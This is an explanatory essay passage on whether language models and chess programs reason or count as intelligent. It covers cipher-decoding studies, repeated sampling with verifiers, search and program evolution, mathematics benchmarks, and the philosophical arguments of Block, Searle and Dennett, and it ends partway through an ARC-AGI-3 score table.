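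Performance also depended on how common the task was. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it appears on the internet more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12, which is no harder. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% for any other shift. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so the severity of this weakness varied between models.

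McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts, without asking for intermediate steps, and claimed only that improbable cases are harder for models, not impossible. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues later tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers. It decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. It handled rare kinds of task much better than earlier models did. It was about equally good at shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were probable, but again better at 13 when they were less probable. Across the four tasks in which the researchers varied the answer's probability, it also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

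The written reasoning may itself favour probable text. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a message correctly but repeatedly doubted the result because it "does not make sense in English". In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked small models which shift had produced strings of random letters. No shift was more likely than another, but each model clearly favoured different ones. Those were not reasoning models, and o1-preview is now two years old, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current leading models.

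People make this kind of error too. Proofreaders miss misprints because they see the word they expect, and it is usually a good idea to check whether a decoded message makes sense. But someone who can reliably move letters back 13 places should be able to move them back 12, perhaps a little more slowly. GPT-4 almost always failed at the rarer 12-place shift, which suggests it had learned particular ciphers more than a general method.

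### Language and thought in the brain

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that producing fluent language and reasoning well are different abilities, though it is easy to assume that a fluent speaker has both. They distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Working out whether a piano fits through a door requires functional competence, even if the question and answer are in words.

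Their main evidence comes from studies of the brain. A network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when people understand or produce sentences, but hardly at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some people with severe damage to this network lose nearly all their language but can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and play chess. Other people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning.

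Mahowald and colleagues concluded that next-token training had brought models close to human formal competence, while their functional competence remained uneven. This fits the BabyLM results, since nearly every sentence gives a model practice at grammar. Models have since become much better at reasoning, often through reinforcement learning or with the help of other programs, roughly as one would expect from the argument.

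The separation in the brain does not prove that a machine needs a similar one. A transformer uses the same layers for grammar and arithmetic, though training may divide the work among different components. But the patients show that people can still think after losing most of their language, so a system that learned everything from text probably learned to reason in a different way from people.

### The level of each likeness

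Models and people can be alike in their output, in the statistics they respond to, in what they represent, or in the procedure they follow. Fluent text shows a similarity in output. The reading studies show a similarity in statistics, because the same words tend to be hard for both to predict, at least until the model becomes too good at predicting them. Brain recordings are evidence about representation only to the extent that simpler factors, such as timing and sentence length, don't explain the results.

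McCoy and colleagues' results don't directly show what procedure a model uses either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes their approach as computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem a system has to solve and predicts where it will make mistakes. Still, GPT-4's failures on the rarer shifts are evidence against a shared procedure for ciphers.

Claude's procedure resembles a human one, to a limited extent, when it chooses a rhyme in advance. Schriefers and colleagues found a separation between meaning and sound by interfering at different moments before people spoke. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by disturbing its representations of the intended content and of the particular word at different layers. If the content mattered only in earlier layers and the word only in later ones, that would be much better evidence of a human-like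 order of steps than a match with reading times.

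## What more search buys a language model

Programs usually draw a language model's tokens at random, so the model can fail at a problem once and solve it on another try. If every attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. In principle, such a model can produce a right answer to most problems without further training.

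But on average two of the 100 answers are right, so someone who picks one at random still has only a 2% chance of being right. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer, called a verifier. For computer code, the verifier can be a set of tests. For mathematics, it can be Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose a model solves an average of two out of 100 problems per run. If it has a 2% chance of solving each problem, 100 attempts per problem should solve about 87 of them. If it always solves the same two and has no chance at the rest, 100 attempts still solve only two. One attempt doesn't influence the next in either case, but all the attempts come from the same weights. If those weights make a false version of a theorem very probable, many attempts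 will rely on it.

### Coverage and recognition

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

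This gain is large, but much smaller than the formula gives. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of repairing any given fault, 30 attempts would have repaired over 99% of the faults. On programming contest problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula gives 86%. The Pythia models, which were probably trained on less code, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

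Brown and colleagues also tested how well common methods pick the right answer when there is no automatic check. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then chose one answer per problem by taking the most common one, by scoring the answers with a second network, or by combining the two methods. The largest gain any method made from the extra 9,900 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

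Voting fails when right answers are rare, because a right answer that turns up twice in 100 attempts loses to a mistake that turns up 30 times. A verifier that makes occasional errors has trouble with rare right answers too. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 200 of 10,000 answers are right, it accepts those 200 and 98 wrong ones, but if only one is right, it accepts that one and about 100 wrong ones.

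Real verifiers make errors. Brown and colleagues checked 122 contest problems and found that 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. For 11.3% of the software faults, the tests could give different results when run repeatedly on the same code.

Coverage can also exaggerate a model's ability, since a correct final answer may be a lucky guess. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, increased its coverage of the mathematics problems from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems and found that over 90% of it was sound, but those answers came from Llama, a much better model.

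When a good verifier exists, several attempts with a cheap model can be better value than one attempt with an expensive model. DeepSeek's model repaired 29.6% of the software faults with five attempts per fault, at a total cost of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7% with one attempt per fault, at a total cost of $51. On the contest problems, however, the larger of two Llama models almost always solved more than the smaller one with the same amount of computation, even though the smaller one could make more attempts.

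### Tree search guided by a language model

In Brown and colleagues' experiments, every attempt started from scratch. A tree search uses its earlier results to decide where to look next. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, added AlphaZero's kind of search to MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion weights that had learned only from text records of board games. Stockfish had supplied the values of the chess moves in its training data. The search works as follows:

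1. MAV reads the position as text and writes out the legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning.
2. The search program turns these estimates into probabilities, which favour the best few moves but leave every move a small chance.
3. In each round, the program follows a line to a new position, as AlphaZero does. MAV then writes out the new board, the legal moves and their values, and the highest value becomes the score of the position.

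AlphaZero needed a separate program to apply the rules during its search, but MAV keeps track of the board without one. If MAV outputs something the search program cannot read, the program avoids that branch. This rarely matters in chess, since MAV gave a legal move in 99.6% of randomly generated positions. Pleiss and colleagues found that general language models often fail in positions of this kind.

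| Rounds of search per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Search added 286 points in all, and each doubling beyond 100 rounds added about 50. By comparison, MAV without search was 55 points stronger than a version with 1 billion weights and less training. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings of the versions with search are not accurate, because they are based on Stockfish's ratings in blitz games, which MAV with search is too slow to play. On the tournament's own scale, the gain from search was 340 points.

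They describe 100 to 1,000 moves per decision as comparable to the number human players consider. That range seems too high, since the masters in Gobet's experiment mentioned 58 positions on average, though they may have looked at more than they mentioned.

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of MAV to write out the search as text, without an outside program. The training texts contained small game trees with values from Stockfish. Given a position, the model lists its best few moves, writes the position after each, evaluates the replies and works back to a choice by minimax. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After following its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its play improved as it wrote larger trees.

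Both designs depend on MAV's estimates of the chance of winning, which it learned from Stockfish, an already very strong chess program. Most uses of language have no comparable program to supply such values. Schultz and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to design a good value function for general conversation.

### Evolving programs

For some problems in mathematics, a proposed solution can be scored exactly even though nobody knows the best possible one. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that uses such scores to improve short programs by a process modelled on evolution.

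One of their problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with n coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line if they add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. With two coordinates there are nine possible points, and the largest cap set has four of them. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 possible points, and the largest cap set anyone had found had 496.

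The researchers wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They left only the rule for setting priorities to FunSearch, and started with a rule that gave every point a priority of zero. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier rules, with a preference for short ones with high scores, and puts them into a prompt with the worse one first.
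2. A language model writes a new version of the rule.
3. The evaluator runs the program with the new rule and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards rules that crash, take too long or give an invalid set.
4. FunSearch stores the new rule with its score.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of rules so that the store doesn't fill with variations on one idea. It periodically deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good rule in one of the surviving populations. After about a million samples, it had found a rule that gives a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions.

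The evaluator also ranks imperfect rules. A rule that gives 450 points is better than one that gives 400, so FunSearch can build on it. Pass/fail code tests and verifiers that only accept or reject complete proofs don't provide this guidance until an attempt succeeds.

The language model's quality seems to have mattered less than the number of attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one, and report that the choice did not affect the results much, as long as the model had been trained on enough code. Human knowledge mattered more than the choice of model. FunSearch did significantly better when people wrote the surrounding program and left it only the critical part to write. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in a rule that FunSearch had found, and used that symmetry to construct better solutions than before.

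In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a more general system built on its Gemini models. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record. It also evolved a rule for assigning work to Google's computers that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

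Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) also reports that AlphaEvolve was sensitive to how its programs were scored. The language model may be easier to replace. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

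### Long written reasoning

A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing needs no outside program to manage its search. It produces one long text, in which it may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. During training, the verifier rewards texts that end in a right answer. The trained model can then attempt questions for which no verifier exists. The version of MAV that writes out its own search is similar, but its training texts prescribed the form of the search, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever kind of text leads to right answers.

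Such a text need not be a search through alternatives. *Reasoning is not search*, a blog post written when people hoped tree search would teach language models to reason, goes through a combination from one of its author's chess games. The player found most of the moves by asking what each had to achieve, such as stopping the queen from defending a certain square, until only one move was left. A reader objected that alpha-beta with good move ordering also examines few alternatives. The author replied that people narrow the options using structure that may be new and specific to the problem, which no existing pruning method does. De Groot's players also narrowed their options this way when they looked for a move that would cut off the king's escape, but they compared candidate moves as well.

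Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

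Suppose a base model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 0.5%. Training raises the success rate on A to 80% but lowers it on B to zero, because the model now always uses the method that worked on A. The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both.

Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. Lucky guesses also make the base models' results hard to interpret, as with Pythia-160M.

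The distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably matters less for long problems. If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but in practice it has gained the ability to prove the theorem. A model that has become reliable at short proofs will also sometimes complete longer ones, which reinforcement learning can then reward. AlphaZero started from random weights and became stronger than any person by building on its own results in this way, though self-play always gave it an opponent it could sometimes beat.

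### Attempts, budgets and better models

A second attempt often solves mostly the same problems as the first. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two runs solved eight different problems in total, so the model solved four of them both times. If each run had an independent 13% chance of solving each problem, the model would have solved fewer than one problem both times on average.

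A test from September 2026 separates the effects of attempts, budgets and models more clearly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and can test its work in Lean as it goes.

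An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
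| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. In total, 14 of its 192 attempts succeeded, or 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success regardless of the problem, the successes would have been spread over about 12 problems, and six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would have been practically impossible. Repeated successes were not always different solutions. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same and that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments.

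Astra solved problems 74 and 126 because it was the better model. It solved both every time it tried, while each of the other models had failed at both within the same budget. That consistency makes luck a less likely explanation for the two-to-zero score.

The other three solutions needed a larger budget, and at least two of them probably needed repeated attempts as well. Each cost more than $300, so Astra would not have finished any of them within the original limit. The benchmark run accidentally tested a larger budget. The software at first counted Astra's tokens at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Almost doubling the budget produced one extra solution, the $405 disproof of problem 1, which Epoch AI left out of the score. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. All the attempts together raised the total from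 two solved problems to five and cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run at its intended budget.

Some of this money paid for verification, since a model has to translate its argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find a proof, but the money might run out before it could finish a version that Lean accepts.

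Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29. Many came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This looks like much faster progress, but nobody can say how much of it came from a better model without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made and what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies often withhold such figures.

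### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. He said this helps for a while, but general methods that can use ever more computation win in the end. He named two such methods, search and learning, and used Deep Blue's victory as one of his main examples.

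Deep Blue fits the rule only partly. Programs that imitated the human method, such as Botvinnik's Pioneer, were less successful than programs that searched more, but Deep Blue also relied heavily on features that people had chosen. Sutton accepted that human knowledge helps in the short term, so this is consistent with his claim. AlphaZero is a better example, since it learned by self-play and still beat Stockfish. It also became practical only once hardware had improved. Plaat recalls that games researchers considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate until 2013, when graphics processors made it practical for one to learn Atari video games from screen pixels.

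The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People no longer told an image-recognition program what to look for, but they designed its network to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and they collected and labelled the examples. Brooks also wanted to count all the resources a solution uses, including computation and energy.

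FunSearch and AlphaEvolve support Brooks on the first point. People wrote most of the program that FunSearch improved, and AlphaEvolve's users spent months on its scores. Unlike Deep Blue's features, much of this human knowledge specified what would count as a good solution rather than how to find one. Sutton's rule seems most reliable where a program can check or score results accurately and with little computation. Where it can't, as with Llama's mathematics answers, more search soon stops helping.

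Language models are hard to place in this argument. They use a general learning method and enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommended, and many people cite his essay in support of building larger ones. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that this approach will stop working soon. But the training text consists largely of things people had already worked out, and from it a language model automatically absorbs far more human knowledge than Deep Blue's programmers put in by hand.

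Sutton himself has doubts for this reason. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people say, rather than learning from experience what happens when they act. He argued that they lack a real goal and get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case where human knowledge helped for a while.

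This criticism applies fully to a base model, but less to a model that has learned from the results of its own attempts. When Lean rejects a proof, the model gets a verdict that doesn't depend on what anyone has written. Such training still starts from human text, and the verdicts cover only tasks that have a verifier. Transformer also points out that a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Astra's failed attempts at the Erdős problems therefore taught it nothing it could use in the next attempt.

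## Whether performance without human-like thinking counts as intelligence

Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world, and GPT-6 Astra has settled mathematical questions that no person had managed to settle. Many people still deny that such machines are intelligent. Their reasons usually amount to this argument:

1. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.
2. Deep Blue and language models produce their behaviour in the wrong way.
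3. Therefore, Deep Blue and language models are not intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than others. The conclusion follows if the "wrong" way means a way that cannot amount to thinking. But people often support the second premise only by pointing out that the machine doesn't work as a person does, which is a much weaker claim.

### Block's conversation machine

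The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known case for the first premise in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against a view inspired by the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. In it, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It might answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter standard that doesn't depend on a judge. A system is intelligent under this standard if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone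 might type. He then described a machine that meets the standard without being intelligent.

Two people can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. In principle, a huge team could list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When someone types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

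The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He compared the machine to Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other.

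Copying only partly explains why the machine is unintelligent. Block added that it would be just as unintelligent if its list had appeared by cosmic accident, without any programmers. It is unintelligent mainly because it does almost nothing except find a matching entry.

### A table that plays chess

A chess version of the machine could play Black and store one reply to every sequence of moves White might make. It would not need separate entries for Black's choices, because the table settles those. If White has 35 choices each time, there are 35^40 possible sequences of 40 moves. Shorter sequences add only about 3%, so the table needs

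35 + 35² + … + 35^40 ≈ 6 × 10^61

entries, or roughly 10^62. Storing each entry on a single atom would take more than 400 billion planets the size of Earth. Shannon's dictionary of chess needs only about 10^43 entries because it lists positions, and many different sequences lead to the same position.

Suppose Deep Blue had chosen every reply in the table, with three minutes for each. For the first 40 moves of any game, the table would then play as well as Deep Blue, and an opponent could not tell them apart by their moves. But Deep Blue would have to calculate each move, while the table's move would only have to be looked up. Anyone who thinks Deep Blue has even a slightly better claim to intelligence than the table accepts the first premise.

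A table for conversation would be far larger. Block assumed 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each thing the other person might say reduces this to about 10^750, because only the other person's 50 sentences then vary. Block did not think the size mattered, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and even a physically impossible machine can refute such a claim if its description contains no contradiction.

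The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested saving the behavioural standard by requiring a system to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the system. The condition is also unclear, because alpha-beta pruning only postpones the explosion in chess, and human thinking may do the same. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly compressed version of Block's machine might pass, but if a system must avoid it entirely, people might fail.

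*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the first premise in another way, by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. For example, a list recorded last year couldn't answer a question about this morning's news. Block considered this example and replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't answer the question either. He also imagined a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds, which would react to new events as well as a person does.

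### What Block's machine does not prove

If Block is right about his machine, intelligent-seeming behaviour is never sufficient for intelligence, but a process unlike human thinking may still count as intelligent. Block imagined Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and make films that people enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He thought refusing to call the Martians intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism".

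Block also did not think that imitating human thought would be enough for intelligence. He described a robot with a computer that holds a complete description of someone's psychology and calculates what that person would say. The steps of the calculation would correspond to the person's own, but Block thought the robot was arguably not thinking. He admitted that he had not fully argued for this. He therefore offers little support to the view that human-like processing separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones.

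Block also did not say exactly what his machine lacks. He called it "richness" of information processing and suggested it might involve general principles of learning and problem-solving. This leaves the second premise of the argument unsupported for Deep Blue and language models. Deep Blue resembled Block's machine when it played moves from its opening book, but it had to calculate its moves in positions nobody had seen before.

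A language model can also repeat text it has memorised. However, Othello-GPT changed its predictions when researchers edited its internal board, which a list of stored games would not do. Astra's solutions to Erdős's problems could not have been copied either, since the problems were unsolved. This originality doesn't prove that Astra is intelligent, because of Block's point about the cosmic accident.

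### Searle on symbols and meaning

The philosopher John Searle made an argument that would disqualify every computer program from counting as intelligent. In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Kasparov was consciously studying the board and planning, and that nothing like that happened in Deep Blue. He argued that the machine processed symbols its programmers used to represent pieces and moves, but that these could just as well have represented dance steps, because they meant nothing to the computer.

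To support this, Searle adapted his earlier "Chinese Room" argument. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room, and people pass him symbols that, unknown to him, describe chess positions. He follows a rule book and passes other symbols back. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside think he understands chess. But he doesn't, even though he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a chess program. Searle concluded that running a chess program is not enough to understand chess.

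Critics of the original argument replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand something he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and so become the whole system. People still disagree about whether this answers the objection.

The chess version also makes the process seem much simpler than it is, because a man who looks up what to do in a book sounds like Block's machine. To carry out Deep Blue's search for a single move, he would have to examine about 23 billion positions, which would take over 40,000 years at one a minute. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to distrust the first impression that nothing in the room could amount to understanding.

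Searle's argument would apply equally to a program that followed Kasparov's reasoning step by step, so it does not depend on the difference between Deep Blue's method and Kasparov's. Searle thought an artificial machine could be conscious if it reproduced the brain's power to cause consciousness, perhaps with a different chemistry, but that no program could do this by computation alone. He thought neural networks were no exception, because an ordinary symbol-processing computer can carry out the same computations.

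Searle's claim that people supply all the meaning fits Deep Blue better than a trained network. Deep Blue's designers decided which circuits would represent which squares. In Othello-GPT, training determined which internal numbers represent a disc, and researchers had to discover them. Searle could still say that this correspondence isn't understanding, but not that the programmers assigned it.

Searle accepted that people can call a chess computer more intelligent than Kasparov if they mean only that it gets better results. He considered this a metaphor, and said the same of pocket calculators. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil denied citing Deep Blue as evidence that computers have superior intelligence. He said he had used it to compare human and machine approaches to chess.

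### Kasparov's verdict

Kasparov changed his mind about what a machine would need to beat him. In *Mind over Machine*, Hoekenga (2007) quotes him as saying in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He thought this was impossible.

In the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way Garry Kasparov had never seen a computer do. He wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he could almost smell the intelligence across the table. He later learned that the machine had calculated every line far enough to find that it would recover the pawn six moves later. The move was just as good, but it no longer seemed intelligent to him. He was evidently judging it by how the machine had found it, in line with the first premise of the argument.

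By 2010, Kasparov had concluded that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". Like an alarm clock, Deep Blue did only one task, but the comparison fits less well with how it chose its moves. An alarm clock goes off at the time its owner has set, whereas Deep Blue's designers could not have found most of its moves themselves.

In the same essay, Kasparov rejected the common belief that excellence at chess is a sign of general intelligence. If he is right, the 1997 result was not good evidence that a machine could write plays. Conversely, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol can now write a play and answer questions about history, but its chess rating is far below a typical grandmaster's.

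### McDermott and Dennett in defence of the machine

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), the longer version of an essay he wrote for the New York Times, the computer scientist Drew McDermott first agrees that Deep Blue isn't really intelligent, because it is so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. By the end, he prefers to call it "a 'little bit' intelligent", because in his view it knew a tremendous amount about a tiny subject.

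McDermott argued mainly against the idea that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He held that any explanation of intelligence must eventually refer to steps that are not themselves intelligent, or it would explain nothing. The neurons in a brain, for example, each perform tiny operations that show no intelligence.

He also distrusted people's reports of how they think. Suppose a grandmaster recognises a position by unconsciously comparing it with 10,000 others until the right one comes to mind. People call this insight, but they would call the same process mechanical if a computer did it and its records showed every comparison.

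McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess with denying that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. The comparison is a good objection to requiring a human-like process, but not to the first premise. A model aeroplane hanging from a crane stays in the air but isn't flying, so it matters how something stays up, even if it needn't flap its wings. McDermott's comparison shows only that an unfamiliar method can be genuine. Block's machine may be like the model on the crane, and Deep Blue like the aeroplane, but the comparison doesn't prove this.

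Dennett argued in MIT Technology Review (2007) that Kasparov's brain was, as far as anyone knew, a massively parallel search engine with very good methods for ignoring unpromising lines. "After all, what do neurons know about chess?" he asked. He thought that saying Kasparov used intuition only meant that Kasparov didn't know how his good moves came to him. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but Dennett pointed out that Kasparov had also learned from the work of generations of players, through coaches and books.

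This is a good answer to the claim that a machine cannot understand anything because its parts don't. But it isn't evidence that Deep Blue understood chess, because a toaster's parts don't understand anything and neither does the toaster.

Dennett probably exaggerated when he wrote that there was no evidence at all that Kasparov's methods were very unlike Deep Blue's, though he accepted that their search trees must have had very different shapes. Human mistakes suggest a deeper difference. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked that the program Deep Fritz could checkmate him in one move. If his brain had unconsciously searched every line even two plies deep (his move and the reply), he should not have missed it. Strong players' brains may well do an enormous amount of computation, but that computation is apparently not an exhaustive search of chess moves.

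### Generality and efficient learning

McDermott's complaint about narrowness suggests a criterion for intelligence that doesn't depend on human-like thinking. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it already knows.

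Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, provided that its designers hadn't built more relevant knowledge into it. The definition also explains what is wrong with the chess table, which would have enormous skill but could learn nothing, because someone else would have to write every entry. It makes the "richness" that Block left vague somewhat more specific, although a behaviourist might say that learning is just more behaviour.

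Deep Blue does very badly by this standard. It could not have played draughts without a new program, and it hardly learned chess, since people supplied nearly all of its knowledge. So McDermott's description of it as a "little bit" intelligent is rather generous. AlphaZero does better because it taught itself, but it needed far more games than any person could play in a lifetime.

Language models are much more general than chess programs. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes one user's informal tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also planned a business after reading the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. The post defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and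 describes the model as "almost" there, with important gaps.

Newer models can also do some of what McDermott said Deep Blue could not. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This breadth is impressive, but a model can be broad because its training covered many subjects, and Chollet's criterion also measures how well it learns something new.

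### Scores on unfamiliar games

Chollet created the first of a series of tests, called ARC-AGI, to measure this. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees only a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean the model completed 60% of the levels.

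The best verified score on the semi-private set, which developers can't freely practise on, was 0.51% in March 2026. By July it was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores, which depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Total cost, Standard (rounded) | Total cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
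|---|---|---|---|---|
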